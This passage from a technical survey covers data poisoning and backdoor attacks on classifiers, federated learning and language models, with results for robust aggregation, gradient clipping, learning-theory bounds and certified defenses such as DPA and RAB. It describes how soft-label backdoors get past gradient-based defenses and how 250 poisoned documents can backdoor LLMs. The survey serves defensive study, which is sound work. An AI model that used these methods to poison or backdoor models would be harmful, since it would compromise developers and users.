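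Attackers who could change only their data did less well. In image classification, Krum and Multi-Krum mostly stopped them, while size limits and the geometric median did not. In a test on tweet sentiment, Krum stopped them but Multi-Krum did not.

Even the defenses that worked harmed honest users. Wang and colleagues gave ten honest devices some of the Southwest photographs with the correct label. Krum never selected an update from any of these devices, and Multi-Krum did so only when several of them happened to take part in the same round. Honest devices with unusual data resemble attackers when an aggregator compares updates only by distance. Adding enough noise also stopped the backdoor, but it reduced accuracy, more so on Southwest planes than on ordinary test images. Such defenses can lower the backdoor's success rate and still leave rare inputs misclassified.

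### Aggregators that did stop backdoors

Qiao, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *On Provable Backdoor Defense in Collaborative Learning*, describe a backdoor as a side task that the model learns alongside its main one. They point out that guaranteeing convergence on the main task does not prevent the model from learning the side task.

*Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) shows that robust training can protect overall accuracy without stopping a backdoor attack. The experiments simulated 20 devices training a network on CIFAR-10 photographs. In one attack, hostile devices reversed the sign of their updates to ruin overall accuracy. In the other, they added a small pixel pattern to images of one class and labelled them as another. The table gives the results with four hostile devices.

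| Aggregator | Accuracy under the sign-reversal attack | Backdoor success | Accuracy under the backdoor attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 10% | 99% | 92% |
| Trimmed mean | 84% | 98% | 91% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 85% | 40% | 91% |
| Geometric median | 86% | 15% | 91% |
| Multi-Krum | 90% | 8% | 91% |
| Bayesian aggregation | 90% | 8% | 91% |

The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. It raised accuracy under the availability attack from 10% to 84% but did almost nothing to stop the backdoor, so a developer who judged it only by accuracy under attack would have missed that failure.

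Karakulev and colleagues' Bayesian method starts with the ordinary average. It estimates each device's probability of being honest from its distance to that average, recomputes the average with these probabilities as weights, and repeats until the result settles. It doesn't require estimating the number of hostile devices in advance. When eight of the 20 devices were hostile, this method and Multi-Krum still held backdoor success to 8%, while the geometric median allowed 96% and the coordinate-wise median 100%.

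Multi-Krum's success in the 2025 test is consistent with its failure against Wang and colleagues' attack. The hostile devices in the 2025 test altered their data but did not shape their updates to resemble honest ones. The 2025 attack also used a common class of images and a visible pattern, so no honest device held rare data that the aggregator might reject.

Lee and colleagues tested RandEigen with 100 devices, 20 of them hostile. On MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, two backdoor attacks succeeded between 19.5% and 34.7% of the time without a defense, and between 3.1% and 14.0% with RandEigen. The success rate of a targeted attack with scaled-up updates fell from 100% to 10%. In a language model fine-tuned to judge sentiment, a backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 6.6%, while accuracy dropped from 94.0% to 92.4%. Without any attack, RandEigen lowered accuracy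 by less than two percentage points. It failed when more than a third of the devices were hostile.

RandEigen improves on the filters of a few years earlier. Those were too slow for large models, so programmers split each gradient into blocks of about 1,000 parameters and filtered each block separately. This let small shifts in many blocks add up. An availability attack called HiDRA exploited this weakness and reduced accuracy on MNIST to about 10% under two such filters, while RandEigen kept it at 93.4%.

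The theorem behind RandEigen explains little of this success. It limits the shift in the average to √20 × (2/ε + 2) times the clean gradient spread when the contamination rate ε is at most 1/12. Lee and colleagues call this bound strong because it does not grow with the number of parameters. But the bound is about 116 times the spread at ε = 1/12 and about 900 times at ε = 1%. For comparison, σ√ε at 1% is a tenth of the spread. The federated tests also used 20% contamination, which is outside the theorem's range. Success rates were low because these particular attacks produced updates extreme enough to detect.

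### Clipping gradients and adding noise

Differentially private training, designed to stop a model from revealing its training data, limits the influence of any single example. It clips each per-example gradient to a maximum length C and adds random noise to the total before each update. In Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, the researchers asked whether this also protects against poison. They used settings too weak for a meaningful privacy guarantee. (With stronger settings, private training can yield pointwise certificates.)

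The targeted attacker crafts correctly labelled examples whose internal features resemble those of the target, then adds them while the developer updates a trained model. The first attacks used a single poisoned example.

| Data and model | Setting | Attack success | Relative loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records, linear | Clip at 0.1 | 46.6% → 9.3% | Under 10% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | Clip at 0.1 | 50% → 21% | 48% |
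| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | Clip at 0.1, noise 0.4 | 50% → 21.2% | 15% |

On Fashion-MNIST, clipping at 1.0 held the attack success rate to 1.3%, a large improvement, but reduced the model's accuracy by 4%. On photographs, the model lost a substantial part of its accuracy.

Clipping no longer prevented the attack when the attacker could use several poisoned examples. On the shopping records, the attack succeeded at least 94.7% of the time at every clipping level, although clipping raised the average number of poisoned examples needed from 1.08 to 5.43. Adding noise at a level of 0.4 cut the success rate to 7.1%, but the model lost 75% of its accuracy, so a classifier that had been right 80% of the time would then be right about 20% of the time.

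The difference arises because poison can build up over training faster than noise does. In a batch of B examples, k poisoned ones can shift the average by up to kC/B, a limit that grows with each one the attacker adds. Noise at level s adds a random movement of about sC/B in any given direction. If the poison points the same way at every step, it contributes up to TkC/B after T steps, while the noise partly cancels itself and contributes about √T × sC/B. With one poisoned example per batch, s = 0.4 and 100 steps, the poison's maximum total is about 25 times the noise. Clean gradients may counteract the poison, except in directions that clean data do not use.

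Clipping also reduced the harm from randomly mislabelled data by more than half but did nothing against a stronger availability attack, so how well it worked did not depend only on whether the attack was narrow or broad.

Ali, Nepal and colleagues (2020), in *HaS-Nets*, later designed a backdoor attack to get past defenses of this kind. They gave the poisoned examples soft labels, which spread the label across classes instead of assigning 100% to one. With ten classes, for instance, a poisoned image might be labeled 40% for the attacker's class and 6.7% for each of the others. Training then doesn't push the model to be highly confident about triggered inputs, so the poisoned examples produce smaller gradients and internal features closer to those of clean data. The model still chooses the attacker's class, because 40% is the largest share. The attack succeeded 63.7% of the time against the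 defense of Hong and colleagues, with an attacker who typically controlled less than 2% of the training data.

Attackers cannot always use soft labels, since many developers accept only a single class for each example. The attack still exposes a weakness in any defense that relies on poisoned examples producing large gradients, because a backdoor can change which output ranks first without making the model unusually confident.

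### How far to trust the tests

Most of these results come from tests on small images, using attacks that were not designed to get past the defense. *SoK* (Abad, Krček et al., 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses from 2018 to 2025 and found both limitations throughout the field. Over 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% were tested on ImageNet. Only nine of the papers reported how stealthy the attacks were.

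Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that researchers almost never test defenses against adaptive attackers, who know the defense and design around it. But by their own count, researchers considered such an attacker for about 58% of the defenses, which still leaves about two in five without such a test.

They also ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, with 16 defenses and five attacks. On MNIST, the best defense kept accuracy near 99% and backdoor success below 10%. On ImageNet, only one defense combined low backdoor success with usable accuracy. The others either left the backdoor working or made the model too inaccurate to use. The spectral signatures defense often preserved accuracy without removing the backdoor, much as Jagielski and colleagues had found with subpopulation attacks.

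This is a reason for caution about the favourable results from 2025. RandEigen was tested on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and one dataset of film-review sentences, and the Bayesian method's hardest dataset was CIFAR-10. HiDRA was an adaptive attack, but it was designed to beat older filters and reduce overall accuracy. Neither group tested a backdoor or targeted attack designed to get past its own aggregator. Abad and colleagues did not test these aggregators, so their ImageNet results do not show that gradient filtering would fail on ImageNet.

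Evidence that a defense fails is easier to interpret than evidence that it works. One successful attack within the allowed budget disproves a general claim of protection, even on a small dataset, while a failed attack leaves open whether another would succeed. The tests by Wang and colleagues are therefore still informative about Krum and the geometric median, although they provide no direct evidence about later filters.

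### A small share can still be enough

The federated tests used up to 45% hostile devices, but someone attacking a language model may control only a tiny share of its training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

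The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. If we treat this share as the contamination fraction, ε is 0.0000016 and √ε is about 0.0013, so a bound of σ√ε on the average gradient would look very tight. At 1% contamination, the bound is 0.1σ, almost 80 times larger.

A simplified model of training shows why the number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share of the data. Suppose each poisoned document moves the parameters a fixed distance u in a direction along which clean text does not move them at all. After one pass through the data, 250 poisoned documents have moved the parameters by 250u. Adding clean text lowers the poisoned share but does not undo this movement, provided that the batch size and step size stay the same. This agrees with Manoj and Blum's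 theorem for simpler learners.

A small ε also makes a variance-based filter less sensitive. With Sever, poison can be displaced by about σ√(11/ε) before it pushes the average score over the threshold. That is 33 standard deviations at 1% contamination and about 2,600 at 0.00016%. The permitted shift in the average is smaller at the lower rate, but each poisoned document can be far more extreme before triggering the filter. Filtering each batch separately would help, because one poisoned sequence in a batch of 1,000 raises ε to 0.1% and lowers the limit to about 105 standard deviations.

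Souly and colleagues did not filter gradients, so their experiments do not show that such filtering fails against 250 poisoned documents. Gibberish is hard for a language model to predict, so it may produce gradients large enough to detect, at least early in training. The experiments also do not show a backdoor in a model that met the conditions of Sever's theorem. Meeting the theorem's sufficient condition of d/ε examples would take about 8 × 10¹⁵ training examples for a 13-billion-parameter model at this ε, and the model was trained on roughly 260 billion tokens.

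The experiments do show that a developer cannot rely on a tiny contamination fraction alone for protection, even if a guarantee stated in terms of √ε looks reassuring.

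## When can a learner protect every single test input?

Some guarantees cover individual predictions. They are harder to achieve than a limit on average error, because they must hold even if the attacker chooses different poison for each test input. Learning theorists have worked out how much contamination such guarantees can tolerate.

### Choosing the poison after the test input

Let S be a clean training set of n examples, and let B(S) be the collection of all training sets that an attacker can make by replacing at most εn of them. Let A(S′)(x) be the label that a learner A predicts for input x after training on S′. An ordinary guarantee limits

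ordinary error = max over S′ in B(S) of Pr[A(S′)(x) ≠ y],

where (x, y) is a random test example from the clean distribution. The attacker has to settle on one poisoned set, and that set determines the predictions for all test inputs. An instance-targeted guarantee limits

targeted error = Pr[A(S′)(x) ≠ y for at least one S′ in B(S)].

Here the attacker sees the test example before choosing S′. The targeted error is always at least as large as the ordinary error, because the attacker could have targeted any input that a model trained on a single poisoned set gets wrong. Sever's guarantee is of the ordinary kind, but for average loss instead of the error rate.

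The ordinary error can be low even when the targeted error is 100%. Suppose inputs come in 100 equally common kinds, and a training set of 10,000 contains 100 correctly labelled examples of each. The learner gives each kind the majority label among its examples. An attacker who may replace 51 examples can give one kind a wrong majority label, by 51 to 49, but doesn't have enough replacements to do this to two kinds. The ordinary error is therefore 1%. But the attacker can choose which kind to attack after seeing the test input, so the targeted error is 100%.

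### Budgets that grow more slowly than the data

*Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) studies the realizable case, in which some classifier in a known class labels every clean input correctly. It proves that any class learnable without an attacker stays learnable under targeted attacks if the attacker's budget b, as a share of the data, shrinks to zero as n grows, for example if b grows like √n.

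If the attacker can't predict the learner's random choices, the learner can simply train on a random subset of √(n/b) examples. With n = 1,000,000 examples, of which the attacker can poison at most b = 100, the subset has 100 examples, and the chance that it contains any poison is at most 100 × 100/1,000,000 = 1%.

An attacker who knew the random choices would poison that subset. Against this attacker, the learner splits the data into √(bn) parts, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. With the same numbers, there are 10,000 parts of 100 examples, and at most 1% of the parts contain poison. The size of the majority also gives a pointwise certificate. However, this learner is improper, meaning its final model may lie outside the original class. For instance, a majority vote of linear classifiers usually has a bent decision boundary that no single linear classifier can reproduce.

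Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody show that targeted attacks can succeed on almost every test input if the attacker's budget stays a fixed share of the data, however small. In their example, clean inputs lie on two circles, one directly above the other, and a flat plane separates the positive upper circle from the negative lower one.

1. The attacker picks a short arc around the target, and the arc diametrically opposite it on the other circle.
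2. The attacker reverses every training label in both arcs.
3. A tilted plane now fits all the labels perfectly.
4. A learner that can learn any such plane from enough data accepts the tilted one and misclassifies the target.

(If the learner is improper, the attacker also shifts the arcs at random so that the target isn't always in the middle.) The attack works for almost any point on either circle, so the targeted error approaches 100% as the training set grows. An attacker who had to choose the poison without knowing the test input could do far less harm. If that attacker poisoned 0.1% of the data, some learners would keep the error on the order of 0.1%.

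The critical contamination fraction depends on the clean distribution. If clean inputs point evenly in all directions in d dimensions, the fraction for linear classifiers is of order 1/√d. For d = 10,000 and enough data, a learner can be certifiably correct on about 99% of inputs at 0.002% contamination. At 20% contamination, an attacker can defeat any proper learner on 99% of inputs, if the learner can learn from clean data at all.

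### The best achievable error

In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) found how the smallest possible targeted error depends on the contamination fraction and the class's VC dimension d. The number of poisoned examples in Manoj and Blum's backdoor theorem also depends on d. For linear classifiers with a boundary through the origin, d is the number of features.

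In the realizable case, the lowest targeted error a learner can guarantee is proportional to dε. Some learner achieves at most 42dε on every distribution. For any class that is not trivially small, there is a distribution on which every learner has a targeted error of at least dε/32 or 1%, whichever is smaller. The constants are far apart, so with d = 10 and ε = 0.1%, the bounds are 42% and 0.03%. Hanneke and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants.

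The dependence on d distinguishes this result from Sever, whose bound on the gradient does not grow with the number of parameters. With 10,000 features, 0.0032% contamination can force a targeted error of 1% on some distribution, whatever the learner does.

The upper bound comes from splitting and voting, with parts of a carefully chosen size.

1. Split the training set into about 7εn parts of 1/(7ε) examples each, and train a classifier on each part.
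2. On m clean examples, a suitable algorithm has an expected error of at most d/(m + 1). For a random test example, the expected share of classifiers that are wrong is therefore at most 7dε.
3. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a sixth or more of them are wrong is at most 42dε.
4. The attacker changes at most εn examples and so affects at most εn parts. This is about a seventh of the total and, even after rounding, at most a sixth.
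5. If fewer than a sixth of the classifiers were wrong before the attack, fewer than a third are wrong after it, and the majority is still right.

Step 4 holds for every poisoned set within the budget, so the attacker gains nothing by seeing the test input first. With 100,000 examples and ε = 0.1%, there are 700 parts of about 143 examples each, and the attacker can affect at most 100 of the parts.

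For linear classifiers with d = 3, this gives a targeted error of at most 12.6% at 0.1% contamination. This is consistent with the two-circle example, which applies only to learners whose error on clean data vanishes as the training set grows. The voting learner's error does not vanish, because its parts stay at 143 examples however much data it has. The two relabelled arcs hold about 0.067% of the data, so around nine in ten parts contain no relabelled example, and the new labels do not change the vote. A genuine pattern that rare would not change the vote either. Protection against targeted poison at a fixed contamination fraction therefore requires giving up on learning patterns as rare as the poison.

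Experiments by Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody are consistent with this trade-off. More accurate models, such as convolutional networks, tended to be more vulnerable to targeted poison, possibly because they memorise more of their training data. Dropout and a penalty on large parameters, two common ways to limit overfitting, did not help.

A developer might prefer one linear classifier to a vote among 700, for instance because it is easier to interpret. Hanneke and colleagues construct a proper learner for linear classifiers, but its guarantee is 20d³ε, which is 54% for d = 3 and ε = 0.1%, compared with 12.6% for the vote. They left open whether a proper learner can do better.

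### Why no learner can do much better

The proof of the lower bound uses inputs so rare that the attacker can relabel every training example of them.

1. Take d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Give d − 1 of them probability ε/2 each, and give the last one the remaining probability.
2. Choose the true labels by tossing a fair coin for each input.
3. The test input is one of the rare ones with probability ε(d − 1)/2. It appears εn/2 times on average in the training set, so there is at least a 50% chance that it appears no more than εn times.
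4. In that case the attacker can give all its copies either label. If the learner's prediction follows the copies, the attacker gives them the wrong label. If the prediction is the same either way, it is wrong half the time, because no other example carries information about this label.

Multiplying these probabilities gives a targeted error of at least ε(d − 1)/8. Allowing for learners that randomise their predictions halves this bound to ε(d − 1)/16, which is at least dε/32 when d is 2 or more. Extra computing power doesn't help the learner, because the training set no longer contains the correct label.

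Jagielski and colleagues prove a related impossibility theorem. They assume that the data come from k separate subpopulations and that the learner's decision on each depends only on examples from that subpopulation, as with the 100 kinds of input. For any training set of size n, an attacker then needs at most n/k added examples to reduce the probability that the learner returns its original model to below one half. If the smallest subpopulation has weight α, fewer than 2αn poisoned examples are enough with high probability.

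Roughly, the attacker matches each of the group's honest examples with a mislabelled one, so the learner has no reason to prefer the honest label. A group with weight α = 0.5% has 50 examples on average in a training set of 10,000. The chance that it has 100 or more, in which case the attacker would need at least 100 mislabelled examples, is below one in 100 million.

The theorem applies to nearest-neighbour methods, mixture models and linear models with more parameters than examples. The evidence that neural networks behave the same way is only suggestive. Jagielski and colleagues give two reasons why the danger may be smaller in practice. A particular algorithm may not decide whole groups at once on a particular dataset, and in their experiments some subpopulations resisted attack and none fell to zero accuracy, even with two poisoned examples for each honest one. The theorem also covers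 only defenses without human input. People could detect an attack with a diverse and carefully annotated validation set, but they would need to know which subpopulations to check.

### When no classifier is perfect

Real data often contain errors or ambiguous examples that no classifier in the class gets right, which is called the agnostic case. Let OPT be the lowest error rate that any classifier in the class achieves on clean data. Without an attacker, a learner with enough data can come arbitrarily close to OPT. Hanneke and colleagues prove that under targeted poisoning, a deterministic learner can achieve an error rate of a constant multiple of OPT plus a term proportional to dε. They show that the constant must be at least 2 for deterministic learners and leave open whether randomness could lower it.

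In the simplest case, there is a single input whose label is positive half the time, so OPT is 50%. Suppose a learner sees 10,000 labels and predicts the majority. The lead of one label over the other has a standard deviation of 100, and changing one label shifts the lead by 2. An attacker who knows the test label and can change 100 training labels fails only if the correct label leads by 200 or more, which happens about 2% of the time. The targeted error is thus about 98%, almost twice OPT, with 1% contamination. With more data, the attacker needs to change an even smaller share of the labels, because the typical lead grows only with the square root of the number of labels.

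### Poison with correct labels

*Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) studies attackers who may add any number of examples but must label them all correctly, as they would have to if a developer checked every label. In the realizable case, such attackers can't raise the average error much if the learner always returns a classifier that fits the whole training set. That classifier also fits the n clean examples, so the usual bounds on its error still hold.

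Individual predictions can still be easy to attack. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, their true labels are all negative, and the learner may label one interval positive. One possible learner chooses the longest interval that contains no training example. With 1,000 random clean examples, this interval typically covers less than 1% of the range, so the error is also below 1%. To attack a number x, the attacker adds negative examples outside the gap around x until that gap is the longest. The learner then labels x positive. This works for every x that is not in the training set, so the targeted error is 100%.

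Another learner labels a point positive only if it lies in the shortest interval that covers all the positive examples. Correctly labelled additions can only stretch this interval towards the true one, so they never create a new mistake. The first learner, like this one, fits its training data perfectly and has low average error, but it is completely exposed to such additions.

For linear classifiers in two or more dimensions, no learner can protect every test input if clean data can lie on the boundary. In the three-dimensional version of the proof, all clean examples lie on one circle on the surface of a sphere. The attacker adds correctly labelled examples on a mirror-image circle that touches the first at the target. The data then fit two explanations equally well, one for each label of the target, so any learner misclassifies the target half the time.

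A margin between the classes makes protection possible, but the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the dimension. For a margin of 1/8 and 10,000 dimensions, Blum and colleagues' lower bound for a targeted error of 1% is about 4 × 10³³ examples. Support vector machines need an exponential number even when the attacker may add only one correctly labelled example. The attacker places this example just across the true boundary from the target. In high dimensions, the original positive examples are all far from the target, so the machine puts its boundary on the wrong side of the target.

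These bounds are for the hardest distributions, and most of them allow the attacker to add about as many examples as the learner already has. If the attacker can add at most t examples, about dt/a clean examples are enough for a targeted error of a, ignoring constants and logarithms. For d = 10, t = 100 and a = 1%, that is 100,000 clean examples. This agrees with the rate dε, since ε is t/n. The same voting method works whether or not the poison is correctly labeled, and some classes need that many examples even when the labels are correct, so checking labels does not make the worst case fundamentally easier when the attacker's budget is fixed.

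### Stable predictions and correct predictions

A pointwise certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but a stable prediction can be wrong. A learner that ignores its data and labels everything negative is perfectly stable. Hanneke and colleagues show that, for two classes, the targeted error is at least as large as both the clean error and the share of unstable predictions, and no larger than their sum. If the clean error is 3% and the attacker can change 10% of predictions, the targeted error is between 10% and 13%.

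*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) describes learners that certify the correctness of their predictions. For each input, the learner either abstains or returns a label and a contamination fraction. The label is guaranteed to be correct if the attacker has changed no more than that fraction of the training data and the true labelling rule belongs to the learner's class.

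To protect against a contamination fraction ε, the learner considers every classifier in the class that misclassifies at most a fraction ε of the training set. The true rule must be one of them, since it can be wrong only on poisoned examples. If all these classifiers agree on a test input x, their answer is correct, and otherwise the learner abstains.

Suppose 1,000 training inputs are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, the true rule labels those above 0.5 positive, and the learner considers all possible thresholds. At 1% contamination, an attacker might relabel the ten examples just above 0.5 as negative. Thresholds between 0.50 and 0.52 then make at most ten errors on the altered data. They classify inputs in that range differently, so the learner abstains there and is right everywhere else. The same attack below 0.5 would make it abstain between 0.48 and 0.50. No permitted attack can remove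 the guarantee for the 96% of inputs outside the range from 0.48 to 0.52.

No learner can certify a larger region. If some other rule in the class differs from the true one on at most 2εn training examples, the attacker can relabel half of those examples to match it. Either rule could then have produced the data with at most εn labels changed, so a learner that certified an answer where the two rules disagree would be wrong under one of them.

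The share of inputs that the learner is guaranteed to cover shrinks as the dimension grows. For linear classifiers on data spread evenly over a ball, Balcan and colleagues show that with 1% contamination and enough data, the learner answers confidently on more than 80% of inputs in nine dimensions. The same formula guarantees only about 34% in 100 dimensions and nothing in 230 or more. A developer can estimate the coverage from the poisoned data by finding the inputs on which all classifiers with a training error of at most 3ε agree.

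The correctness guarantee applies to every input, including inputs that never appear in clean data. In the earlier two-dimensional backdoor example, linear classifiers that fit the clean data disagree about triggered inputs, so a learner that must withstand the attacker's budget abstains on them. The targeted error does not cover triggered inputs, because it averages over clean test inputs.

The guarantee depends on the true rule being in the class. If no classifier fits all the clean data, Balcan and colleagues give a weaker guarantee, that a confident answer is wrong only when every classifier with low error would also be wrong. A very flexible class is more likely to contain the true rule, but it makes the learner less useful. A large neural network can often fit its training data whichever label it gives to a new input, so the learner would abstain on almost every input.

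### Which of these learners can be computed

Splitting and voting takes little more time than training the separate classifiers. The versions by Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody run in polynomial time if the original learner does and the budget grows no faster than n raised to some exponent below 1. The general bound of 42dε concerns how much information the data contain, and Hanneke and colleagues set aside computation time. For linear classifiers, however, support vector machines satisfy the error bound in step 2 of the proof, so a vote among them achieves 42dε in polynomial time. The proper version also has to find a single linear classifier that agrees with the vote wherever the majority is large, but the proof shows only that one exists.

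To compute correctness certificates, the learner needs a procedure that finds the classifier with the fewest training errors. It runs this procedure twice for each test input x, once requiring the classifier to label x positive and once requiring it to label x negative. Suppose the best classifier makes 20 errors on 10,000 training examples when x must be positive and 150 when x must be negative. If x were truly negative, the true rule would make at least 150 errors, all on poisoned examples. So the positive label is correct unless the attacker changed at least 150 examples.

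No fast procedure of this kind is known for linear classifiers on general poisoned data. The same obstacle affects the certificates of Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody for inputs spread evenly over all directions. Balcan and colleagues avoid it with a polynomial-time algorithm for linear classifiers on log-concave data, a family that includes Gaussians. Their algorithm first uses an existing defense against untargeted poisoning to find a classifier with low average error, then answers confidently only on inputs far enough from that classifier's boundary. It assumes a weaker attacker, who chooses the poisoned examples but not which clean examples they replace.

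## How is a single prediction certified against poisoned training data?

Hanneke and colleagues bound the error of their voting learner in advance, averaged over all test inputs. After training a model, a developer can often prove how many poisoned examples the prediction on one particular input would withstand, a guarantee called a pointwise certificate. The proof needs no assumption about the clean distribution, but the training method must limit how much any one example can affect the outcome. Developers can limit this by training separate models on separate parts of the data, adding random noise to the data before training, or adding noise during training, as differential privacy does.

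### Splitting the data and voting

In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA), Levine and Feizi (2020) turned splitting and voting into a practical method for deep networks. A fixed rule, called a hash function, assigns each training example to one of k parts. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after dividing by k. Labels are numbered, and ties in the vote go to the label with the lower number.

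The rule must depend only on the example itself. If it used the example's position in the file, an attacker could change every part by inserting one example at the top, which would shift all the others by one place. Training must also be deterministic, so that the same part always produces the same model.

Under these conditions, inserting or deleting one example changes one part and therefore at most one vote. In the worst case that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. Let n_c be the number of votes for the winner c. The prediction then survives

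⌊(n_c − max (n_c′ + t_c′))/2⌋

insertions or deletions, where the maximum runs over all other labels c′, and t_c′ is 1 if c′ would win a tie against c and 0 if not.

Suppose 100 models cast 70 votes for "cat", 20 for "dog" and 10 for other labels. After 25 changes, the count could be 45 to 45. The prediction survives 25 changes if "cat" wins ties, and 24 if "dog" does. Altering an example counts as two changes, because it is equivalent to deleting the old version and inserting a new one, possibly in another part. The prediction therefore survives 12 altered examples in either case.

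The developer can compute the certificate from data that are already poisoned. If the attacker made at most 24 changes, undoing them also takes at most 24 changes, so the clean training set would have led to the same prediction.

When the attacker can change labels but not images, the certified budget is larger because each model can learn from all the images, using only the labels in its own part. The table shows the budgets at which Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images.

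| Training set | Insertions or deletions | Label changes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 digits | Over 500 (0.8%) | Over 600 (1%) |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 photographs | 9 (0.02%) | Over 300 (0.6%) |
| German traffic signs, 39,209 photographs | 20 (0.05%) | 176 (0.4%) |

Nine insertions on CIFAR-10 is very few compared with known attacks. The gradient matching attack of Geiping and colleagues altered 500 CIFAR-10 images, which counts as 1,000 changes. The certificate therefore does not rule that attack out, although the vote might still defeat it.

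Later methods build on the same idea. Bagging trains each model on a random sample of the data, and its certificates hold with high probability, not certainty. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) splits the data into smaller parts and combines them into larger, overlapping training sets. *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round of voting, which raises the budgets of both DPA and Finite Aggregation.

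### The price of splitting

Even a unanimous vote among k models withstands at most k/2 changes to the training data, so certifying against more changes requires more models, each trained on less data. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) measured this tradeoff on ImageNet, using 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

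| Parts | Largest possible budget | Accuracy | Correct label among the top 100 guesses | Training time | Time to classify 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 52.5% | 97.0% | 5.3 hours | 15 seconds |
| 4 | 2 | 32.1% | 92.0% | 3.3 hours | 32 seconds |
| 9 | 4 | 23.6% | 86.9% | 2.9 hours | 59 seconds |
| 16 | 8 | 18.3% | 83.2% | 2.9 hours | 119 seconds |

With 16 parts, the model loses almost two thirds of its accuracy, and the certificates cover at most eight of the 1.28 million images. The loss is much smaller on the easier task of naming 100 candidates. As a rule of thumb, Wang and Feizi suggest setting the number of parts by dividing the size of the training set by the number of examples one model needs for acceptable accuracy. If 10,000 examples are enough, a million examples allow about 100 parts and a budget of at most 50. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022)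 proposes that no defense can beat this ratio by more than a constant factor.

Computation was less of a problem than accuracy. The computation needed to run a network grows roughly with the square of its layers' width, so Wang and Feizi divided the width by √k so that, in theory, k narrow models would need about as much computation as one wide model. Training became faster, but classification took eight times as long with 16 parts, partly because the final layer still had to cover 1,000 classes.

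The vote also gave some protection beyond the certified budget, depending on how easily a model could learn the trigger. Wang and Feizi added a black square to the centre of training images and relabelled them. With a one-pixel square on 1,281 images, the attack worked 67% of the time against a single model and 0.35% of the time against a vote of 16. A faint trigger takes many examples to learn, and each of the 16 models trained on only about 80 of the poisoned images. With a square 16 pixels wide on 384 images, the attack worked at least 97% of the time against both the single model and the vote.

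### Adding noise to the training data

DPA assumes that one changed example can make a model vote for anything. If the attacker can make only faint changes, the developer can mask them with random noise. This technique, randomized smoothing, began as a defense against inputs altered at test time, and *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) applied it to backdoors. The developer adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every training input and trains a model, repeats this hundreds of times with fresh noise, and takes a majority vote among the models.

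To derive the certificate, join all the training inputs into one long vector. If the attacker adds a pattern δᵢ to example i, the vector moves by a distance

D = √(Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖²).

The noisy versions of the clean and poisoned vectors form two overlapping clouds of the same shape, with centres D apart. Suppose a label wins a share p_A of the votes in one cloud, and let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. In the other cloud, the label wins at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − D/σ). The worst case is a model whose votes change across a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. By the same argument, a runner-up with share p_B gets at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + D/σ). The winner stays ahead if

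D < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 90% and 10%, D can be at most 0.64. A trigger added to r training examples contributes √r times its length to D, so its length can be at most 0.64 if it appears on one example and 0.064 if it appears on 100. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white has length 1, which exceeds the limit even when only one image is poisoned.

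The certificate also covers only changes to inputs. It compares the poisoned training set with one that has no triggers but keeps the labels the attacker assigned. Weber and colleagues note that their method can still fail against an attacker who flips labels.

They trained 1,000 models each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 200 for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. To reduce computation, they started from pretrained networks and fine-tuned them on 0.1% of the training images for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1% for ImageNette. The attacker used a one-pixel trigger of length 0.1. The two right-hand columns count only triggered images that had fooled an ordinary model.

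| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary → RAB | Triggered images classified correctly | Correct with a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.7% → 92.6% | 41.2% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.9% → 56.7% | 42.9% | 24.5% |
| ImageNette | 93.0% → 91.6% | 38.6% | 15.9% |

On ImageNet, noise therefore reduced accuracy far less than splitting did, but it certified only a minority of these images against a very faint trigger. Weber and colleagues found a way to compute the smoothed vote exactly for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which avoids the repeated training. On a spam dataset, the smoothed classifier had a clean accuracy of 98.4% and certified 36.4% of the triggered messages that the ordinary version had misclassified.

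### What a certificate means for a triggered input

Let A(S)(x) be the prediction on x after training on the clean set S, and let τ be a trigger. A certificate computed at the triggered input x + τ guarantees that

A(S′)(x + τ) = A(S)(x + τ)

for every poisoned set S′ within the budget. In other words, the model gives the same answer that clean training would have given on the triggered input. That answer may still be wrong. A sticker that covers half a road sign could fool a model trained on perfectly clean data, and the certificate would then guarantee the same mistake.

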